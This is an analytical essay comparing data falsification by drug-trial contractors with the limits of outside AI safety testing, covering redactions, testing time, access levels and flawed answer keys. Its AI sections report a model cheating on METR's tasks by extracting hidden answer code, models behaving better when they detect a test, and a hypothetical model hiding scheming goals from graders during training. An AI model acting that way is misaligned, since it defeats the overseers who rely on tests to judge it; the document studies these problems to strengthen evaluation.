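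A notice like this is more informative when redactions are rare. Suppose a quarter of the passages in a draft are damaging to the developer. The developer redacts 90% of those, and 30% of the rest because they contain real secrets. Redacted damaging passages then make up 22.5% of the draft (0.25 × 0.9), and other redacted passages also make up 22.5% (0.75 × 0.3). A redaction therefore has a 50% chance of hiding something damaging, twice the chance for an average passage.

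Suppose a quarter of the passages in a draft report are damaging to the developer. If the developer redacts 90% of the damaging passages and 90% of the rest, a quarter of the hidden passages are damaging too, so readers have no reason to think a redacted passage is more likely to be damaging than any other. Anthropic redacted so much of the key evidence that readers can infer little from the redactions about which way that evidence points, and they have to rely on METR's description of it.

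### The August risk report

METR's access did allow it to clarify a public statement by Anthropic. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two.

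METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two."

Anthropic's public statement was literally true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But few readers would have guessed how close the figure was, or that Anthropic thought it might have passed two. Anthropic may have omitted this to keep the summary simple, and according to the private report, the true figure could have been lower as well as higher. Still, readers depended on someone with access to the private version to notice the difference.

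Anthropic apparently let METR publish this criticism even though the report was private and Anthropic's right to redact was broad enough to cover it. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use that right simply to remove unwelcome findings, but weaker evidence about future reports, because the contract would have let Anthropic decide differently.

### Which secrets need protection

Developers have a strong argument for some confidentiality. If testers could publish everything they saw, developers would show them much less. METR could compare the two versions of the August report only because Anthropic trusted it with the private one.

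A report that explained how Anthropic had sped up its research could also make AI more dangerous, because competitors could copy the method and leave everyone less time to make the models safe. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is therefore a legitimate safety concern. But the same information is commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial interest led to a particular redaction.

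Some findings would help criminals if testers published them immediately. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* therefore separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. A security vulnerability, such as a universal jailbreak, is clearly undesirable, could soon help someone do serious harm, and has a specific technical fix. Transluce warns the developer about these vulnerabilities before publishing.

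Most of the problems Transluce finds in models' behavior and safeguards are behavioral flaws, such as those that make a model unreliable or harm its users' wellbeing. Warning the developer before publication helps less with these flaws, because they may have no quick fix. Constantin reported that OpenAI's September principles ask assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. That is sensible for a jailbreak, but without a deadline it could delay a report on deception until the model stopped being deceptive.

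Most of these clauses could protect secrets just as well with narrower wording:

| Clause | What it protects | What it could hide | A narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written approval for any publication | Secrets and factual accuracy | Any result, through refusal or silence | The tester may publish if the developer raises no valid objection by a deadline |
| The tester's work is confidential | Details of unreleased technology | The result itself | Only material from the developer is confidential, not the tester's conclusions |
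| Redaction of any non-public information | Training methods and business plans | Embarrassing evidence that contains no trade secret | A short list of permitted reasons, with one stated for each redaction |
| Attestation for what employees say | Accuracy | Problems that nobody wrote down | The tester may publish a claim as unconfirmed, with the developer's reply |
| No results on internal-only models | Plans for future products | Dangers in models that staff already use | The tester may publish the danger without identifying the model |
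| Time for fixes before publication | People whom attackers could harm | Flaws that have no fix | A fixed limit, with extensions only for security vulnerabilities |

A clause requiring the developer's approval before publication is the hardest to defend, because a developer can point out factual errors without having a veto and can publish a reply if the tester disagrees. Redaction for a few stated reasons is much easier to justify, especially if the tester can tell readers what kind of evidence is missing.

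In Transluce's pilot, a dispute over whether a passage contains a secret goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Every step is within OpenAI or the foundation connected with it. Drug companies have less control, because the regulator receives the trial data even if a contract keeps the results out of a journal.

AI developers could come closer to that arrangement by letting a second evaluator or a government institute read the unredacted report. That reader would keep the redacted material confidential but could state publicly whether the redacted version gave a fair account of the evidence. In the METR case, such a reader could have told the public whether the hidden evidence supported an estimate of about two, without revealing anything useful to Anthropic's competitors.

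## Whether contractors produce worse data in drug trials

Drug companies often hire contract research organizations (CROs) to collect or measure the trial data they submit to regulators. Since 2011 regulators in the United States and Europe have rejected work from at least seven CROs, mostly after concluding that staff had falsified records or tampered with samples. All seven ran bioequivalence studies, which makers of generic drugs use to show that their copy reaches the blood in the same way as the original.

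### How a bioequivalence study works

Althunian, Alzenaidy and colleagues (2024) describe the usual design in *Bioequivalence trials for the approval of generic drugs in Saudi Arabia*. At least 24 healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original, with a break in between. Half take the generic first, and the other half take the original first. Staff take blood samples after each dose, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug they contain. Plotted against time, the measurements form a curve that rises as the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body clears it.

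Statisticians compare the height of the curve's peak and the area under the curve, which reflects the total amount absorbed. For each, they calculate the geometric average of the ratio of the generic to the original, with a 90% confidence interval. In a geometric average, a ratio of 0.5 balances a ratio of 2. The whole interval must normally lie between 0.80 and 1.25, though regulators set stricter limits for drugs where a small change in dose matters.

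Suppose the average ratio for a generic is 0.85, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.95. It fails, because the lower end is below 0.80. Now suppose that for a third of the volunteers, someone in the laboratory replaces the generic sample with a second sample of the original. Those volunteers now have a ratio of about 1, so the average becomes

0.85^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) ≈ 0.90.

If the interval keeps the same relative width, it now runs from just above 0.80 to about 1.00, and the generic passes. A statistician who analyzed these data correctly would still reach the wrong conclusion.

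### Cetero, GVK and Semler

Cetero Research measured blood samples in Houston for drug companies around the world. Each batch, or run, included control samples. If the controls gave a wrong reading, the chemist had to discard the run and start again. Cetero paid its chemists by the number of runs they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income. In April 2009 Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the machines, warned the company that many chemists were falsifying data. He had photographic evidence that operators had switched control samples between runs, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

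The laboratory's door records supported him. The FDA's inspection report (2010) noted at least 1,900 instances in which the technician named in a record had not yet entered the building when the work supposedly began. Cetero said staff had entered false times to earn extra pay for weekend work, but Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA says Cetero faked docs, manipulated samples at lab* (2011) reported that the FDA did not accept this explanation. An employee had also told the FDA that practice runs were used to "fix" results before they went into the official file.

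Cetero Research (2011) replied that it had discovered the false times and reported them itself. It made that report within a week of Briscoe's call to the FDA. Its lawyer later said that six chemists had committed the fraud, that the company had fired them, and that nobody had shown any test result to be wrong. The FDA's lead investigator, who had inspected the laboratory many times over the previous decade, remembered its records as suspiciously clean.

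French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's activity) over at least five years, according to the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences* (2015). Inspectors found irregularities in all nine trials they examined, according to Medical Xpress' *EU suspends sale of 700 generic drugs made in India* (2015). An electrocardiogram does not measure how much drug is in the blood, so the false recordings did not directly show that any generic differed from the original. The agency rejected the studies because so many staff had taken part for so long that it could no longer trust the site's other data.

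Inspectors found more direct evidence at Semler Research in Bangalore, where a spreadsheet on the company's server documented how someone had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples. Semler acknowledged this in its first reply to the FDA but said it could not tell who had created the file. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Semler later sued, claiming that somebody had planted the spreadsheet and that an independent audit had found no manipulation. The case doesn't rest on the disputed spreadsheet alone, because the World Health Organization inspected Semler separately and also found manipulated samples. Pharmafile reported that the WHO's concerns included trials of three HIV drugs.

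### Results that reversed halfway

In November 2019 the FDA inspected two unrelated Indian CROs, Panexcell and Synchron, in the same week. In one study at each, the volunteers seemed to split into two groups around the midpoint. The inspectors asked the companies to analyze the groups separately. These are the ratios of peak concentration, with their 90% confidence intervals, from the agency's letters to Panexcell and Synchron:

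| | Earlier volunteers | Later volunteers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panexcell (12 + 12 people) | 0.71 (0.65–0.78) | 1.42 (1.24–1.62) | 1.01 (0.87–1.16) |
| Synchron (41 + 31 people) | 1.36 (1.16–1.59) | 0.74 (0.61–0.89) | 1.04 (0.90–1.19) |

Each group fails by itself, but the combined data pass. The earlier and later ratios are also roughly reciprocals, since 1 ÷ 0.71 is about 1.4, close to 1.36. The results would look like this if someone saw that a study was failing and swapped the remaining volunteers' generic and original samples.

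Both companies blamed natural variation. The FDA replied that natural variation would be spread among all the volunteers and would not change direction halfway through. It concluded that both had submitted falsified data.

Synchron's study also contained 16 pairs of volunteers, one earlier and one later, whose blood curves were nearly identical. Inspectors found a page in a loose notebook that listed 14 of the 16 pairs. Synchron said the employee in charge of the freezer used it to track samples that needed retesting. But 66 volunteers had such samples and the page listed only 28, and he had not fetched the samples for 13 of those 28. The notebook is unusually strong evidence of falsification, because people seldom keep a list of the data they falsify.

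Austrian and German inspectors at Panexcell had also found exceptionally similar samples from different people, according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*.

A Spanish inspection of Synapse Labs, in Pune, led to an EU-wide review in 2023. The FDA then analyzed studies that Synapse had done for American applications. In one, the ratios varied as expected among the first half of participants but stayed close to 1 for the rest. In another, Synapse had replaced valid measurements with repeat measurements, which turned a failing study into a passing one.

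A Synapse study of an iron product had four groups of volunteers, dosed a few days apart. The ratios for total iron in the first three were 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22, and the product would have failed on those groups alone. The ratio in the fourth group was 0.83, which brought the study within the limits. One odd group can occur by chance, so this study alone would prove little, but the FDA had found similar anomalies in several others.

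### Matching skin samples at Raptim

The FDA detected the most recent case, at Raptim Research near Mumbai, by comparing studies the company had done for different clients. The studies tested drugs on donated human skin. Raptim divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces, used ten for the generic and ten for the original, and measured how much drug passed through each piece over time, which produced a separate curve for each piece.

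The FDA (2025) found that curves from donors in one study nearly matched curves from different donors in another. The studies were done about a month apart for different sponsors, and eight donors were involved. The FDA found the same problem in a second pair of studies, also done for two sponsors.

Raptim answered that well-controlled experiments can produce similar curves. But its data showed large differences between pieces of skin from the same person, so such close matches between different donors were hard to explain. With few exceptions, the matching curves differed by less than 20% at each point, which Raptim's rules allowed between two measurements of the same sample. The FDA concluded that Raptim had apparently retested or reused samples whose results it already knew, and recorded them as coming from other donors.

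Raptim also removed 14 of the similar curves from one study and showed that the product still passed. Panexcell and Synapse had already made the same argument, which is weak because it doesn't explain where the suspicious curves came from or why anyone should trust the rest. An outside auditor hired by Raptim found no sign in the records that staff had reused samples, but the FDA pointed out that people who falsify data would not be expected to write down how they did it.

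The FDA was also concerned about Raptim's blood tests because Raptim had thrown out valid runs after repeating them, which would let a laboratory keep testing until it got the result it wanted. The agency did not conclude that these data were false. It decided to consider the blood studies case by case, but rejected all the laboratory studies on skin and other materials.

The FDA took a long time to warn the public:

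- **March 2019:** Inspectors raised concerns about rejected and repeated blood-test runs.
- **April 2023:** Another inspection found similar problems. The FDA then analyzed the data and found the matching skin curves.
- **August 2024:** The FDA asked Raptim to explain them.
- **March 28, 2025:** The FDA published its notice.

The notice therefore came 23 months after the last inspection and six years after the first concerns about the blood tests. The gap between the skin studies and the notice is less certain, because the FDA removed the studies' dates from its letter. Citeline's *US FDA Finds ‘Significant’ Data Integrity Breaches In CRO Raptim Studies* dates the problem studies to 2019–2023, which would put the notice between one and six years after them. But the FDA (2025) gives the same years for its inspections, so Citeline may have mistaken the inspection dates for the study dates.

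### How many medicines relied on the data

The number of affected products is hard to establish, particularly in the United States, where the FDA treats the link between a drug company and its CRO as confidential. The best figures for Panexcell and Synchron come from Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*, and those for Semler come from FDAnews' *EMA Suspends 136 Drugs Due to Flawed Bioequivalence Studies*. AIS Health's *News Briefs* (2024) reports a Bloomberg estimate of the United States figure for Synapse. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) and *Synchron Research Service* give the European figures for those two companies.

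| CRO | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cetero | About 100 drugs, including 81 generics | Seven medicines withdrawn |
| GVK | No figure | About 700 forms and strengths to be suspended, 300 kept |
| Semler | No figure | 136 drugs to be suspended |
| Panexcell | 100 to 200 generic applications, together with Synchron | All medicines that relied on its studies |
| Synchron | Included in the figure for Panexcell | About 100 medicines to be suspended, 20 kept |
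| Synapse | Possibly hundreds of drugs | More than 400 medicines tested, about 35 kept |
| Raptim | No figure | No figure |

These counts are not comparable. In the GVK figure, 10-milligram and 20-milligram tablets of the same drug are counted separately. The European figures also include drugs that may be good, because a medicine was on the list if its maker lacked adequate data from another source.

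Regulators reported no evidence that any of these medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. In the Cetero case, the FDA had reviewed new submissions for 21 drugs by 2013 and found no difference between any generic and its original. This is moderately reassuring about the drugs and suggests that much of the falsification at Cetero saved work without hiding a bad product. Reports of side effects are much weaker evidence, because few patients or doctors will notice if a blood-pressure tablet delivers 15% less drug than it should.

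Other evidence suggests that some of the false data did hide bad results. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), by an FDA official, describes an unnamed CRO where some studies passed with fewer volunteers after failing at another CRO with many. More volunteers usually make the confidence interval narrower, so a truly equivalent product should pass more easily in the larger study.

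### The Ketek safety study

Bioequivalence studies are small and mostly take place at one or two sites. In a large trial, a CRO may check on hundreds of doctors, as in the safety study of the antibiotic Ketek. Its maker, Aventis, enrolled about 24,000 patients in 2001 and 2002, after the FDA asked for more evidence about risks such as liver damage. Aventis hired PPD, a CRO, to monitor the sites.

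The doctor with the most patients, Anne Kirkman-Campbell, had enrolled more than 400 people in a small Alabama city. Ann Marie Cisneros, who visited the practice for PPD, told Congress in 2008 that she had found many warning signs, including consent forms that looked forged. She reported her concerns to PPD, and Aventis also learned of them. Aventis analyzed the site's data, decided they did not show fraud, and included the site in the study it sent to the FDA.

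An FDA inspection then found that Kirkman-Campbell had invented patients' data. She later pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison. Aventis maintained that it had seen sloppy work at the site but had not recognized it as fraud. Cisneros testified that she, PPD and Aventis had all known about the fraud. In 2007 the FDA formally warned Aventis that it had failed to monitor the study properly.

Outsourcing is hard to blame for the false data in this case. Aventis would have needed outside doctors to see the patients even if its own staff had monitored the trial, and the CRO's employee noticed what was wrong. The failure came afterward, when people with a stake in finishing the study had to decide how seriously to take her. An in-house monitor might have reached the right executive more easily, or might have been more reluctant to accuse the company's own project of fraud.

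### The Ventavia allegations

In November 2021 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reported allegations against Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the roughly 150 sites in the main trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. Brook Jackson, a regional director who had worked there for about two weeks in September 2020, said Ventavia had falsified data, employed poorly trained vaccinators, followed up slowly on side effects and risked revealing to staff which patients had received the vaccine. Ventavia dismissed her on the day she complained to the FDA.

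Ventavia said it had investigated the allegations and found them unsubstantiated. Pfizer said its own investigation had found nothing that threatened the integrity of the trial. The *BMJ* had internal documents and photographs that supported some of the complaints, and other former employees described similar problems. The FDA inspected nine of the trial's sites before fully approving the vaccine, but none of Ventavia's.

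Jackson sued Ventavia, Pfizer and the CRO Icon under a law that lets private citizens sue on behalf of the US government over fraud against it. A judge dismissed the case in 2023, partly because the government had known of the allegations and kept buying the vaccine. Jackson filed an amended complaint, the government asked the court to end the case, and the judge dismissed it again in August 2024. Jackson appealed. The rulings did not decide whether Ventavia had falsified anything, because the case never reached trial.

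Even if her allegations were true, they would hardly affect the vaccine's main result. Ventavia enrolled about 1,000 of the trial's 44,000 participants. Across the whole trial, 8 vaccinated people and 162 people on placebo caught Covid-19, an efficacy of about 95%. If Ventavia had hidden ten cases among its 500 or so vaccinated participants, an infection rate more than twice the placebo group's, efficacy would still have been about 89% (1 − 18/162). A large trial with many sites can still be reliable despite bad data from one contractor, but a bioequivalence study usually can't, because one laboratory measures everything.

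### From scandals to a rate

These cases don't show how often contractors falsify data, because nobody knows how many honest studies there were for each false one. Darby Kozak, a senior official in the FDA's generic drug office, called such problems "uncommon" compared with the number of applications the agency approves, which was 900 in 2024, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA official says data integrity issues are the main reason for ANDA delays*. Kozak also said that data integrity accounted for 75% of the delayed reviews in a six-month pilot. But delayed applications were a small fraction of the total, and a suspicion can delay a review without proof of fraud.

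There must also be cases that no one has detected. Routine inspections missed the falsification at Cetero for years, and regulators inspected Synapse several times before they found anything serious.

Even an accurate count of contractor scandals would need to be compared with a count for companies' own laboratories, which have had scandals too. In 2019 Novartis dismissed scientists at AveXis, a company it owned, over manipulated test data in the application for a gene therapy, according to PharmTech (2019). If contractors run 90% of bioequivalence studies, about 90% of falsified studies will come from contractors even if in-house laboratories falsify studies at the same rate.

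Regulators are also more likely to catch bad data from a contractor than from a company's own laboratory. A CRO that tests products for dozens of companies is worth inspecting because one visit covers many drugs. Comparing studies with each other, the method that exposed Raptim, also works best when a laboratory has run many of them. The FDA can compare 1,225 pairs of studies if a CRO has run 50, but only three pairs if a company's own laboratory has run three.

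No published study appears to compare data quality in contracted and in-house trials. The closest figure comes from Althunian and colleagues, who reviewed 590 bioequivalence trials submitted to the Saudi regulator. The regulator rejected 69 trials and recorded a reason for 51 of them. It rejected at least 21 (3.6% of all the trials) over concerns about the center that ran the trial. Some of these centers merely lacked Saudi accreditation, and the review did not separate contractors from in-house sites.

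The Saudi figures better show the risk of generalizing from scandals. Six of the seven CROs that American and European regulators rejected were Indian, but India's rejection rate in Saudi Arabia was lower than Egypt's (48.8%), Canada's (12.8%) or Jordan's (8.4%). One of Egypt's three centers accounted for most of its high rate. Which laboratory does the work may therefore matter more than its country, and perhaps more than whether a sponsor owns it.

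In a fair comparison, outsiders would retest a random sample of stored blood from studies of similar drugs, some run by CROs and some by sponsors' own laboratories, without knowing who had tested it first. Nobody has done this yet. The documented cases prove that contractors can produce false data on a large scale for years, but not that they do so more often than sponsors.

### Three ways outsourcing could make data worse

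Contract research organizations (CROs) compete for contracts, and a laboratory that bids too low may be tempted to skip work or avoid the cost of repeating a failed study. Pollution auditors in Gujarat often charged less than a proper audit cost and filed false readings, which makes this plausible. But the CRO cases offer little evidence for it, because regulators investigated the laboratories' data, not their prices. Cetero paid its chemists per run, which clearly rewarded speed over care, though a drug company could pay its own chemists the same way. Panexcell told the FDA that it was a small firm and might have missed errors through ignorance, but Cetero was large and also failed.

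A sponsor sees less of what happens in a contractor's laboratory than in its own. Most sponsors try to compensate with audits, but these seem poor at catching deliberate falsification. Synapse, a contractor, told the FDA that sponsors and independent monitors had audited it and reported no critical problems. An auditor who checks whether records are complete and follow the rules can easily approve a study in which someone has switched the sample tubes.

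Sponsors could have caught some of the false data without visiting the contractors. At Panexcell and Synchron, the reversal halfway through was visible in a single study, so the sponsor could have found it just by plotting the volunteers' ratios in order. But at Raptim, the matching curves came from studies for different companies, and neither company could see the other's data, so only Raptim and the FDA could have noticed the match. This is a disadvantage of outsourcing, because a company that ran both studies itself would have had both sets of curves.

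A sponsor may also not want to look for problems in the data. The maker of a generic wants its study to pass, and finding a suspicious pattern in a passing study could delay it by months. In the Ketek study, the sponsor received a warning and kept the data anyway, so closer contact with the site might not have helped.

When one contract research organization (CRO) tests products for many companies, a single dishonest team can corrupt the data for all of them. Each failure then affects more drugs, though failures are no more common. Suppose 1,000 drugs need testing and every laboratory has a 2% chance of being dishonest. If each drug has its own laboratory, the number of drugs with false data will usually be close to 20. If ten CROs test 100 drugs each, the average is still 20, but there is an 82% chance that no drug is affected (0.98^10) and an 18% chance that at least 100 are.

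The problems at GVK and Synapse affected hundreds of medicines because so many drug companies used those laboratories. The number of medicines is therefore weak evidence of whether the average contractor is worse than the average in-house laboratory. Sharing a laboratory also helps regulators detect problems. The matching curves at Raptim came to light only because two of its clients had sent their studies to the same regulator.

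## Whether outsourcing weakens AI safety tests

Most of the documented faults in outside AI tests involve testers having too little time, seeing too little of the model, or relying on questions with wrong answers. These differ from the faults regulators have caught in drug trials, where contractors falsified data. Some of the faults in AI tests arise because the tester is an outsider, but others would be just as likely if the developer's own staff ran the test.

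### How many days testers get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside tests of serious risks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. The table below gives eight entries from that list. The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

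| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
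| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 15 weekdays, up to its final report |

None of these testers worked for 20 business days, although METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The figures show no steady trend and leave out models with undisclosed testing times. But some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks.

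In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that the longest access external testers had before a release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. Outsiders cannot confirm the figures for Google DeepMind and xAI, because neither company named its testers.

METR's evaluation of o3 suggests that a short test can miss some of what a model can do. The work took 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR. METR warned at the time that it had tried only simple harnesses and that the model would probably have performed better with more effort. METR also did not have access to the model's private reasoning.

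When testers have little time, they mostly run the tests they already have. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before release. It expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. This was better than giving a weak one, but it left readers without Apollo's judgment of the model.

Testers may also be unable to run enough attempts. Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of attempts, a tester who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98^200). With only 50 attempts, the chance is 64%.

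A developer can also refuse access entirely. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily. He thought this was why testing periods were short and access was limited. A developer's own safety team may also be short of time before a release, but it does not need to negotiate for access to the model.

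### Which versions they test

OpenAI let at least some outside testers use GPT-5 without safety filters, as well as a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. xAI and Z.ai also reported giving outsiders a helpful-only version. Google DeepMind turned off the filters for outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Future of Life Institute lists no helpful-only version, so refusals may have hidden some of what Gemini could do.

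METR had broader access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to using the Codex harness. It also answered METR's questions about risks inside the company.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5 after OpenAI had deployed it broadly inside the company, too late to prevent any harm from that early use. xAI and Z.ai said their outside tests came before broad internal use.

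### Why weak elicitation understates danger

A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that testers didn't elicit it well, so most testing shortcuts make a model look less capable than it is. In UK AISI's simulated networks, for example, models were still improving at the highest token budget. OpenAI recommends that testers describe a score in such cases as performance under a particular budget, not as the limit of the model's ability. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If each attempt at an attack costs $20, a criminal can expect a success for about $2,000 even if the attack works only 1% of the time.

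Some errors make a model look more capable. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
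| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores from OpenAI.

OpenAI's own staff would have had the same trouble measuring a model that cheats, so outsourcing did not cause the problem. But when METR's test failed, METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's figures, which made its conclusion less independent.

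Some models recognize when they are being tested and behave better during the test, which is a problem for in-house teams too. But in-house teams can look for signs of this in the model's internal activity, which outside testers usually cannot see. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside testers need access to the model's internals as well as its answers.

### What a test of the final version misses

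Suppose a model, halfway through training, writes in its private reasoning that it will please its graders now so that it can pursue its own goals later. The developer notices and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning. The final version never writes anything like this. Either the model has lost those goals or it has learned not to write about them, and a tester who sees only the final version may not know there is anything to investigate.

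Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the training itself. According to the essay, the final version of a scheming model can escape detection only if it both avoids visible misbehavior while its developers are watching and has reasoning they can't understand well. Earlier in training, at least one of these conditions may not have held.

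Apollo proposes three ways to look for such evidence:

- **Testing checkpoints.** Outsiders test versions of the model saved during training. The developer could run the tests for them, but direct access would let them follow up on anything odd.
- **Inspecting data.** They examine the examples, practice tasks and rewards that shaped the model, to learn whether training rewarded the bad behavior.
- **Reviewing decisions.** The developer records each problem it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

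These reviews could happen during training, so they wouldn't have to delay a release, but they would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it hopes to do this work itself. It accepts that developers know their own training far better than outsiders could, but argues that they have little commercial reason to search for a problem that no customer will notice.

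Apollo may see only a small part of training in its pilot inside OpenAI. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI said the pilot would include training records, monitoring information and help from its staff.

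### Three levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to the full workings of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from earlier versions and versions without safeguards | Retrain the model on the tester's own data and see the probabilities of its possible next words | See and change the model's internal activity |
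| **Information** | Outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions and details of its safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests | Full internal test reports and detailed information about the training data |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suitable for** | A minor update or low-risk model | A model with much greater abilities | A release decision that depends on the test |

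Deeper access can make a test much more efficient. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. A tester who can only ask the question would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With AL2 access, the tester could read the probability directly. Retraining can also bring out an ability that the model hides or refuses to use.

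Testers need both deep access to a model and enough time to use it. A backdoor, which is hidden behavior set off only by a particular trigger, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even with more time, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. Deep access is also of little use to a tester who has only three days.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. A tester could use the probabilities to work out some of the model's design, or misuse a version without safeguards, but they think contracts and technical controls can manage both risks. They found no case of outside testers having AL3 access to the inside of a closed model.

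They based the levels on public information, which is incomplete. For instance, they found no company that had given testers more than 20 business days, although xAI reported giving more than five weeks. Still, the disclosed testing times suggest many outside tests fall short of AL1. A developer's own staff can have AL3 access whenever the company allows it, so limited access is the clearest disadvantage of using outside testers.

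### How bought-in questions and judgments reach a developer

Developers and testers often buy the material for a test. Typically, the buyer describes the questions it wants, and a data firm recruits specialists to write them with reference answers. Other specialists review the work before the developer runs the test and publishes a score. Readers usually cannot tell who wrote an answer or how long the reviewer spent checking it.

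Outside testers can also supply expert judgments and attempted attacks for a developer to assess. Google DeepMind paid outside testers to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose their own methods, then gave their analyses, raw data and test materials to the company's staff to rate.

Good test material can be very expensive. Chris Canal, head of the testing firm EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. He said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One developer suggested letting its model search for new flaws on the open internet instead.

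OpenAI considers broken test problems common enough to treat as a standard risk. Some have a wrong answer key or a missing file, so a capable model fails. Others leave the answer where the model can find it, so a weak model passes.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data supplier, released it in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, attracted partly by a $500,000 prize pool.

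In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, used an AI literature-search tool and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's creators then had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Experts can disagree about a correct answer, so neither figure is an exact error rate, but both are high.

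The selection method probably made the problem worse. The creators sent a question to human review only if leading AI models got it wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong answer keys. Nearly all 50 will pass this filter, because a model that answers correctly will not match the key. If the models fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those pass too. Questions with wrong keys then rise from 5% of the total to 21% (50 ÷ 240). Human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but according to FutureHouse, they did not have to fully verify an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

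Humanity's Last Exam does not measure dangerous capabilities, but similar errors in the answer key of a test that does could hide a serious risk. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model scores 85% on a virology test, and 20% of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score about 80%, so no model can reach the threshold by knowing virology. A model that knows 85% of the correct answers will score about 68% (0.85 × 0.8). A score well above 80% would suggest that the model had seen the answer key.

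The developer could find this fault cheaply by having independent specialists recheck a random sample of 100 answers before setting the threshold. In-house specialists also make mistakes, so their answers need the same check. But a developer can ask its own employee to explain a strange answer, while there may be several companies between the developer and the person who wrote a purchased question.

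### Who paid for FrontierMath

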